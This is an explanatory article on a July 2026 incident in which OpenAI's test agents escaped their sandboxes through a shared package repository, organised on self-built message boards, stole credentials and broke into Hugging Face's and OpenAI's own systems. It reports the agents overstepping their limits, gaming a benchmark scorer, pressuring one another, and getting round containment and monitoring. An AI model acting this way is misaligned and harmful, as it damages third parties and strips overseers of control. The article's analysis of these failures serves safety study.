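# OpenAI's AI agents and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

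## The test, the models and the terms involved

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to do either. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

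*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published with the technical report on 26 August, points to three kinds of cause: models that behaved in ways the company did not want, safeguards it had not extended to its internal tests, and early warnings it handled badly. It is still unclear how much each cause mattered, and most of the argument depends on details of the test, the computers it ran on and the models involved.

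### Agents, sandboxes and the package repository

An agent is one running copy of an AI model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, continuing for days if its budget allows, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. A developer can run many copies of the same model at once, each with its own task. From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on the test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a colleague from the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

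Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes had a command line, the programming language Python and a way to install software. The company controlled their network connections separately and set the rules for each task. Some agents could browse the web through a filtered service, while others, including those in this test, had no internet access.

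The agents still needed software from outside. Programmers seldom write everything from scratch. They install compilers, debugging tools and code libraries as ready-made packages from public registries on the internet. Without such packages, an agent could not do much of the work that OpenAI wanted to measure, but an open internet connection would let it look up answers or attack other people's systems. OpenAI therefore set up a package repository, an internal service from which sandboxed agents could install software. For this it ran its own copy of JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product, inside the research network.

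When an agent requested a package, the repository could supply a stored copy or fetch the package from a public registry and keep a copy for the next request. The repository therefore had an internet connection, although the agents did not. OpenAI gives two sensible reasons for this design: it reduced direct contact between sandboxes and the outside world, and it made installation more reliable. But it also meant that every such sandbox stayed isolated only if the repository used its connection solely to fetch packages.

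OpenAI had separated the agents' computers from one another, but they all had access to the same repository. Many sandboxes used the same credential for it (a password, key or token that gives access to an account or system). As METR notes, Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see traces of what other agents had installed.

### ExploitGym

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that Wang, Schiller and colleagues introduced in May in *ExploitGym* (2026). Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes the project as a collaboration led by UC Berkeley. Academics there and at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University designed the benchmark. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their companies' models and helped run some of the experiments. Two of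 the sixteen authors worked at OpenAI.

ExploitGym measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. This can be difficult, because many flaws do nothing more obvious than crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes skill. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison argued in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that a model able to act on flaws is much more dangerous than one that can only find them.

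All 898 tasks come from flaws in real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs in 161 open-source projects, 185 from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The maintainers had fixed every flaw before it entered the benchmark. For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the fix. A separate machine runs the vulnerable program, and the agent has to make that machine execute code with privileges the agent should not have.

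To prove that it has done so, the agent must retrieve a flag, a piece of secret data which the benchmark places where no legitimate use of the program could reach it. In the paper's scheme the flag is necessary but not sufficient. A second AI agent acts as judge: it reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the first one really used the flaw it had received. An attack through some easier flaw fails, and so does a copy of a published attack. Wang and colleagues checked two such judges against 58 attempts that humans had labelled, and found that one agreed with the humans every time and the other in 56 cases. (OpenAI's own scorer, the automated program that decides whether an agent has passed, left this second check out.)

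Because of the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed only 120 tasks despite capturing 210 flags, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 157 despite capturing 226. In most of the remaining cases, the agents had found another flaw in the same target while studying the first and switched to it. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of skill, and it is very different from breaking into another company. But it showed, two months before the breach, that strong models readily abandoned the assigned flaw when a different one led to the flag.

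The totals of 157 and 120, about 17% and 13% of the tasks, were the best in May 2026. Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, and the researchers had switched off the target programs' standard defences. When they switched the defences back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Claude Mythos Preview solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reported OpenAI's own, higher figure for a newer model in November, though OpenAI's test conditions may differ from the paper's.

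The highest possible score is unknown because Wang and colleagues did not have a proven attack for every flaw, and they acknowledge that some may not permit one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. The researchers expected agents to look for answers elsewhere. In their own experiments, they used a network filter that allowed little beyond routine package installation, partly for security and partly to stop agents from cheating by searching the web.

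### Why the test ran without the usual safeguards

Two things normally restrict a user's access to a model's hacking ability. One is the model's tendency to refuse, which it acquires in training. The other is the set of production safeguards that OpenAI applies to the products it sells: system prompts (standing instructions to the model), classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, and AI reviewers that check risky actions before they run. Removing these safeguards does not remove the model's tendency to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some security work without the safeguards, and that the company trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often.

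A test like ExploitGym shows almost nothing about a model when safeguards are in place. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an attack in the others, so this result describes the filters. A developer also needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past them, to decide how strong the filters must be and whether the model is fit for release. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments under programmes that lift the filters for approved security research, though GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times.

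OpenAI followed the same reasoning in July. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it runs such tests without production classifiers to estimate a model's maximal capabilities, and that all the models involved had "reduced cyber refusals". That phrase could refer only to the missing classifiers or also to some change in the models. METR established that neither of the two main models was "helpful-only", the industry's term for a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Outside evaluators work similarly. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version that OpenAI called "railfree".

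Leaving out the classifiers and reviewers that would spoil the measurement also removes a chance to catch an agent escaping the test environment. Containment then depends more on the sandbox and on whoever is watching it.

### Hugging Face and the two models

Hugging Face runs a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists publish AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. Anyone can download the public material, but owners can keep a dataset private or approve each reader individually. The company's servers also open and process uploaded datasets so that visitors can view the contents in a browser. OpenAI is a customer and has published datasets there. Much of the material on the site concerns benchmarks, which made it an obvious place for an agent to look for answers. METR mentions one restricted dataset with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark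 that shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has never released. OpenAI calls it IM1, for "Internal Model 1", and METR calls it HPIM, after OpenAI's description of it as a highly persistent internal model. METR estimates that IM1 accounted for about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, but cannot rule out a small contribution from other models.

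The internal research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained the model to advance capabilities including collaboration among several agents and persistence, which means working on a hard problem for a long time instead of giving up. It also says that only a small number of staff used the model, for research. The model was one of a group of research models on which OpenAI began reinforcement learning (explained below) in May and June 2026.

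OpenAI caused some confusion on 21 July by describing the model as a "pre-release model", which sounded like a coming product. A week later the company added that it was an internal prototype that it had never planned to release. METR did not examine whether such a model might still influence products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for them. METR also could not run the model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training and use from METR's text to protect intellectual property. The public therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of how the model was developed.

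GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July while the tests were under way, introduces it as the flagship of a family of three models. The card places all three in the "High" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Unlike the version customers use, the copies of Sol that took part in the breach ran without classifiers and with other safeguards reduced. Another internal model appears in OpenAI's account only on 19 July, in the intrusion into the company's own systems.

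### Reward, misalignment and written reasoning

Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model attempts many tasks, an automated program usually scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The score approximates what the developer wants, sometimes poorly.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. People do it too. If a call centre pays its staff for every call they close, some will hang up on customers with difficult problems, which raises the number of closed calls but makes the service worse. OpenAI gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Language models mostly cheat by finding the answer on a public website or in earlier versions of a program. OpenAI points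 out that a clever shortcut is often what a user wants, which makes it hard to separate useful shortcuts from reward hacking in training.

In a test such as ExploitGym, unlike in training, the score does not normally change the model. Habits that earned reward in training can still carry over into the test.

Misalignment, the broader term, means that a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users do not want. An agent that breaks into a company only to pass its test therefore counts as misaligned, even if it does not aim to cause harm. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a person directs a capable model at a victim.

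Much of the evidence about what the agents were trying to do comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts that included it. Developers also use this text for chain-of-thought monitoring, a safeguard in which another model reads the reasoning and raises an alarm if it finds signs of trouble. Both uses can fail because a model can act on considerations it never writes down.

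## What the agents did, from April to July 2026

Agents first misused OpenAI's package repository in April 2026, nearly three months before any of them ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In the early cases, which were minor, an agent in training lacked a file and looked for a way to get it. But each success left something that later agents could use, such as a note or a route to the internet, and by July hundreds of agents were working together. OpenAI has published a list of the main events, with dates in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

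| Date (2026) | What happened | Which barrier failed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents leave a first stray file in the package repository | Limits on what agents could write there |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Separation between agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository | The block on internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the repository | The repository's access controls |
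| 4 July | The repository collapses under the agents' activity; OpenAI has a fresh copy running by 6 July | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board | The internet block and the separation between agents, both for the second time |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them | None, since the credentials were already public |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's handling of uploaded datasets |
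| 12 July | Agents extend their control to several Hugging Face clusters | Separation between Hugging Face's internal systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out; agents regain administrator control of OpenAI's repository | The rebuilt repository's access controls |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Isolation of the repository's machines from the rest of the cluster |

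A cluster is a group of computers that a company manages as one system. Companies use several clusters partly to keep a break-in at one from spreading to the others.

### Notes in the repository

OpenAI records little about the file of 20 April beyond its date, which is before the company began its May and June training runs on new research models. Its detailed account starts on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried to reach the internet through the repository. It failed, but happened to leave a file there.

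Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It had judged in its chain of thought that this would probably not work. From 13 May, other agents exploring the repository found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into the first message board. The shared credential that the agents used to install packages also let them leave files, so they did not need a security flaw to do this.

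On 13 May, an agent in the same experiment was looking for the same protein file. It could browse the web through OpenAI's filtered service. It suspected that the task came from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's credential that was already exposed on the internet.

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the repository itself, relying partly on information from the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated experiment found six exposed Hugging Face credentials. They used some of these to operate other people's accounts, creating a private dataset and setting up small applications that passed on their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity contributed to its agents' breach of Hugging Face's servers in July, more than six weeks later.

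It is less clear which model was responsible in May. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, attributes the first message board and the events of 26 May to the internal research model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on the video of the same talk, lists two training runs. One began on 7 May with an experimental model, and the other on 11 June with a new, "highly persistent" model that could read messages left by earlier models. The second description fits the model that drove the July attack. If Willison's reading is right, the message board already existed when that model began training. OpenAI confirms at least that the model trained during the period when agents had an unintended board and internet access.

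### Administrator control and the collapse

From 4 June the agents could make the repository contact any address on the internet, and by 17 June they were holding two-way conversations on a second copy of it. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used the shared credential, which should have allowed little more than installing software, to obtain an administrator's credential. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" Within half an hour, agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a related alert on 27 June but let the test continue. By 29 June the agents were running their own programs inside the repository.

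The agents then used the repository so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised changes, took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a fresh copy into service on 6 July, blocked the known route to administrator control and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Starting afresh unintentionally erased the message board. The people leading the response did not yet understand what it was.

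OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The repairs had dealt with the route to administrator control, but the repository still had its own internet connection, and agents could find ways to misuse it. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent succeeded and opened a public page listing faults in Google's browser project.

### The new message board

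By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages in the repository, without the credential OpenAI had withdrawn. The most important board appeared at about 23:00. METR traced it to an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its ExploitGym task. The agent had concluded that the task was impossible because the flaw it had to use was in code whose output the rest of the program ignored. It posted a request for ideas. It did not know about the earlier board, and when others replied, it assumed that they had all discovered messaging independently.

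When another agent found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200, nearly all running on the internal research model, joined the attack on Hugging Face.

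These figures are estimates, and METR relied on AI agents to read most of the material. To check whether it was missing many participants, METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the main board's activity. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages passing through the repository in that period. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services.

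Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without carrying out the attack the task called for. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, a check OpenAI had left out. Most of the work on the board before 11 July went into finding a way past that nonexistent check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort.

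### How the board organised itself

On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget arrived on the board. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI had part of the name removed. PHASEONE10841 gave PHASEONE[big] its notes and handed over the research. PHASEONE[big] soon decided to delegate, and divided the work into projects with named owners. METR estimates that it issued about a fifth of the assignments on the board that day, and that its share had fallen to about a twentieth by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

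Other agents generally did what PHASEONE[big] asked, although no one had given it any authority. It had more time than most and a good set of notes. Agents also organised themselves without a coordinator. Some with identical tasks formed teams, and many chose a project to join from the messages they saw. Most messages were more ordinary than the assignments. Agents passed on information or ideas in about 37,000 messages, and asked a question or made a request in about 19,000.

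PHASEONE[big] also appointed recruiters. Several projects needed experiments that could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, for example by permanently crashing its target program. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to run these experiments. One message told an agent to go ahead "if you accept permadeath". Another agent promised to run such a test and then tried to put it off. A third pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the stalling agent's chances were already gone and the result could save hundreds of others. The stalling agent appears to have given in.

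On 9 July, an early volunteer known as 53927 agreed to try to force its own container (a closed-off part of a computer in which a program runs) to restart. It announced the experiment and never came back. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents' messages grew more worried, and then they warned everyone not to repeat it. An agent working alone could not have learned anything from this, because it would have disappeared. The result stayed on the board, and agents were more careful about forcing restarts afterwards.

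The agents improved the board as they used it. When it became too crowded to read, one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first, and the practice spread. The agents also developed ways to share large files in pieces. For equipment that several of them depended on, agents could use HOLD to ask others to stop and VETO to block a proposal, and only the "owner" of something could change it.

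Sometimes these rules worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A second agent had a spare copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It tested the copy, looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

In other cases the rules had little effect. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, far too little time for anyone to read the message and reply, then took the silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and rushed to reverse the change before the wrong program ran. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents complained that one participant kept dozens of processes running on the company's servers, blocked everyone else's work and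 ignored requests to pause.

The agents also could not be sure who was speaking, since anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unintended action. Another agent then introduced digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages come from the same sender. At least 19 agents adopted them and sent 429 signed messages that day. One recipient considered checking a signature but seems to have acted on the message without doing so.

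METR concludes that the agents on the board reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. It is harder to judge how much the organisation helped overall. In the days METR studied, the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer, and some of their joint projects rested on guesses. For instance, they spent a long time trying to predict when containers would restart, and made several confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

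### From exposed credentials to Hugging Face's clusters

On 9 July, the agents prepared their bases for the attack. An agent looking for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, was using to run a related benchmark, CyberGym. The application was open to the internet without a login. Agents took full control of the customer's container and found no solutions in it, but kept it as a base because its internet connection was more flexible than the one through OpenAI's repository. The same day, an agent found a user's exposed credential for a software-storage platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Agents used the user's account to store tools, further credentials and data until 13 July.

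PHASEONE10841 had meanwhile noticed a restricted CyberGym dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found some in a public Hugging Face dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all with write access to the site, whereas METR mentions two working ones. The credentials were of little use at first. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, but Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots.

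At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset uploaded by 38148c got past the protections on how Hugging Face's servers process such files. The agent received internal files from the server, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, the live systems that run the service. It could not yet run programs there. Less than half an hour later, the credentials were on the message board.

Other agents stopped their own work. One, MARB051, decided that this mattered more than its current project, raised an alarm and set up a place on the board for work on Hugging Face. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share of them taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%, though some may have joined only briefly. By the afternoon, most of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face.

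At 16:07, an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server for the first time. METR attributes this to an agent called JAN183411, which then became a leading coordinator of the attack along with another agent, LILY. The two assigned the other agents to separate "lanes". When JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset out, others waited for its signal. PHASEONE[big] played only a small part and seems to have lost interest once it became clear that Hugging Face's systems had no connection to its task.

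The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers, the servers that process datasets. During the evening they gained root access, or complete control, on at least one underlying machine. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private code, internal network and staff messaging service. Around midnight, an agent used a stolen credential to list about 54 destinations within the company's systems. It also gained administrator-level access to one cluster, at first only to view what was there. Early on 12 July, agents started their own programs in two connected clusters. They had gone from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

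GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part in this. One Sol agent repeated the step that let agents run code, this time on a different worker, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get further. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten rows of a protected dataset with a credential it had found on the board.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators, including JAN183411, had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why the agents stopped together, but it suspects that an outside process ended them, because no agent had mentioned that so many were about to run out of budget.

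The attack slowed but continued, and some of the most serious thefts came after the coordinators had gone. On 12 July, agents copied a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. They also collected credentials from workers in four regions, including those for Hugging Face's production databases and dozens of keys for other companies' services. Late that evening they connected the Modal customer's container to Hugging Face's internal network. Shortly before one o'clock on 13 July, almost a day after the coordinators had gone, they downloaded four private code repositories (where a company keeps its programs' source code). The attack could continue without the coordinators because the credentials and notes on the board were still there after the agents that posted them had gone.

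The agents also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private programs, which made the company's automatic checks run a small piece of their code. The change was never released. Later on 13 July, Hugging Face cut the agents off and had Modal close the container they were using. Some agents did not understand what had happened. One received an error message, assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

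Hugging Face's own reconstruction is similar. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The count starts two days before the first break-in because the company recovered much of its evidence from the container at Modal. Activity peaked at 7,677 actions on 11 July, then fell to 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the actions failed. These failures did not stop the agents, because they could try many routes at once and needed only a few to work.

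### The attack on OpenAI's research cluster

The agents also kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July, one tried to make its target computer load an altered version of the CyberGym software. It placed the altered version in the package repository, but OpenAI found no evidence that any computer ran it. On the morning of 13 July, agents again took administrator control of the repository, through a flaw that the repairs a week earlier had not fixed. This time they also stole the key the repository uses to sign administrators' credentials, which let them issue new credentials at will.

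Nobody shut the agents out over the next six days, because OpenAI did not discover the intrusion until 19 July. That day, agents broke out of one of the repository's containers and took control of the machine running it, whose operating system had a recently published flaw. From there they spread to other machines. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found the stolen key and tools that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. This model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release, but its later-stage training was different.

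By the end of the day, the agents had administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. They read 956 entries in the company's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the tool OpenAI uses to detect intruders. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet. At 17:34, one agent captured the flag for its assigned task. Three minutes later, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests.

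In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 sections of the repository that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster. The company treats these events as separate from the Hugging Face breach because they did not help the agents get into Hugging Face. METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, so OpenAI is the only public source for the attack on the cluster.

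### What the agents took and what they left unharmed

At Hugging Face, the agents had access to far more than they appear to have used. The company found that they had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches on its dataset service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the lockout, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. The company had also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. Many people download models and software from Hugging Face, so a tampered file could have spread the attack to them.

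Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials, and it advised its users to replace theirs as a precaution. Some private material also ended up in public datasets on Hugging Face, which agents used to pass stolen data to one another. The agents encrypted some of this data, including a private benchmark archive, but OpenAI does not say that the rows Sol copied were encrypted.

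OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked. The agents had taken over one customer's container on Modal but not the service itself, and Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". At Organization 1, OpenAI found no sign of harm beyond the misuse of a single user's account. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 30 July that OpenAI had disclosed access to four public services besides Hugging Face. In its technical report a month later, OpenAI described break-ins or account misuse at two of them, Modal's customer and Organization 1, which it did not identify.

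## The case that containment and safeguards failed

OpenAI's first public explanation, on 21 July, was mostly about a test environment that failed to contain the models. OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" and wrote that the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package repository. It described them as "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym and ready to go to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI had deliberately left its product safeguards off. It concluded mainly that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do. Its immediate remedies included tightening infrastructure controls, even if that slowed research, and repairing the faulty software. It mentioned alignment only briefly, as one of several things to strengthen.

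Many security specialists also blamed the models' environment, but they doubted that it had been well isolated in the first place. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, by the law professor Kate Klonick (2026), quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick objects that OpenAI presented a failure of control as a story about capability. A company looks impressive if its model escapes strong containment, but careless if the containment was weak. Klonick thinks legislators who accept OpenAI's version will want kill switches for overly powerful models, when the breach called for incident reporting, independent audits of containment and liability for harm to third parties.

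### A test that asked for hacking

The argument starts from OpenAI's instructions to the models, which were to attack software by complex routes. An agent that broke into a machine was therefore, up to a point, following instructions. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Woodward thinks the agent cheated but did not go rogue.

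The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly argues that such a system is meant to get around restrictions and break into servers. He explains the agents' habit of switching to a different flaw as the ordinary unpredictability of language models. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that people chose the goal, tools, computing budget and permissions. A large number of automated actions does not prove that the system had a hostile aim of its own.

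Newport wrote in late July, before the public knew about the message board, and described one program carrying out one odd plan. That description is hard to reconcile with hundreds of agents that worked on the attack for days and discussed it among themselves. The point about the assignment still has some merit, because these agents had permission to hack and the dispute is over which machines that permission covered.

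### The shared service inside the boundary

The security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) makes the most detailed case against the design in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI gave each agent its own container and controlled the network separately, which Horatau considers reasonable. But it also let every agent write to the same package repository and connected that repository to the internet. This undermined both the rule meant to keep agents apart and the rule meant to keep them offline.

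The shared credential made this worse. Horatau explains that the repository treated all the agents using it as the same user. Once one agent had used it to gain administrator access, the separation between their containers gave little protection. A shared credential also makes it harder to establish which agent did what, yet OpenAI's technical report lists poor attribution of models' network activity among the risks its controls were meant to reduce. The other risks it lists are uncontrolled connections and forbidden destinations. The list does not include agents contacting one another.

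On 9 July, two agents independently gained complete control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt as intended, but the agent got out through the repository instead. The weakness was that the controls could not stop an agent from using a service that was allowed to connect.

OpenAI stresses that nobody had known about the flaws in the repository, which is a fair defence for only some of the escapes. It had tested the sandbox beforehand and could not repair flaws it did not know about. But the first message board required no flaw, and the break-out into OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July relied on one that was already public.

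Later agents found a stolen signing key in a part of the repository that anyone could read without a password. Leaving that part open was a design fault. Horatau blames a poor clean-up after the first compromise for the key, but the key was stolen a week after that clean-up.

OpenAI could also have predicted that the agents would find new flaws, since strong models had already found some in ExploitGym's own targets. A company that tests agents' hacking ability has reason to expect them to try to hack any software they can reach, including the software that supports the test.

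Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, says in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that one with access to a package service was never truly sealed. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect computers from the internet. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, likewise told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to disconnect the test. But Saxe did not know the details of the setup and considered the testing itself "totally normal".

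Complete disconnection limits what agents can do. OpenAI says that some work needed packages or web access, and that it balanced security against usefulness according to the threat as it then understood it. It could have loaded packages in advance, but agents would then have lacked any tool that staff had not anticipated.

### The safeguards that OpenAI left off

OpenAI had to remove the classifiers that block hacking to measure its agents' hacking ability, but not every safeguard interferes with such a test. An agent can still attack its assigned target if a monitor reads its reasoning and alerts a person, or if it has been told to leave other people's systems alone.

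In its August summary, OpenAI writes that before the breach it used chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and on most internal use of coding agents. The monitors did not run on these tests. The agents also worked without the system prompts and action reviewers that steer OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's later experiments suggest that these would have made a large difference. An anonymous OpenAI employee had told Booth in July that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default.

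OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for any test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It evidently believes it can monitor such a test without ruining the measurement, which makes the earlier lack of monitoring harder to defend. Stephen Casper of the Harvard Kennedy School was surprised to read, in a separate OpenAI post from July, that the company had only recently begun to evaluate an agent's whole sequence of actions together. He told Scientific American that such evaluation should be standard.

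*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, that OpenAI relied on an assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test. An agent that later obtains an internet connection or somebody's password poses a different risk than it did when it began the task. Alabi thinks each such change should prompt a new decision about whether to let the agent continue.

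### The "outlier scenario"

In August, OpenAI also argued in its technical report that the breach was "an outlier scenario" in which several rare things happened together: the benchmark contained impossible tasks, the models persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. If the breach required all three, it is weak evidence about how the same models behave elsewhere, and removing one might have prevented it.

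Some evidence supports this. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Dubach also warns that we cannot infer from one unusual test how often agents will do such things. For the same reason, we cannot conclude from it that such events are rare.

The argument that unusual conditions seldom coincide holds only if they arise independently, and here OpenAI had brought them together. It had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration. It gave some agents far more room to reason than its products offer, on a benchmark whose designers had acknowledged that some tasks might have no solution. Even independent conditions can be expected to coincide for some agents if the test is large enough. If three such conditions each applied to one agent in ten, all three would apply to one in a thousand,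 or about 20 agents in a test with 20,000. The main July board started with a request for help from a single stuck agent.

The combination was not new, though it may have been unexpected. Agents had also built a board in May, after one of them could not reach a file it needed.

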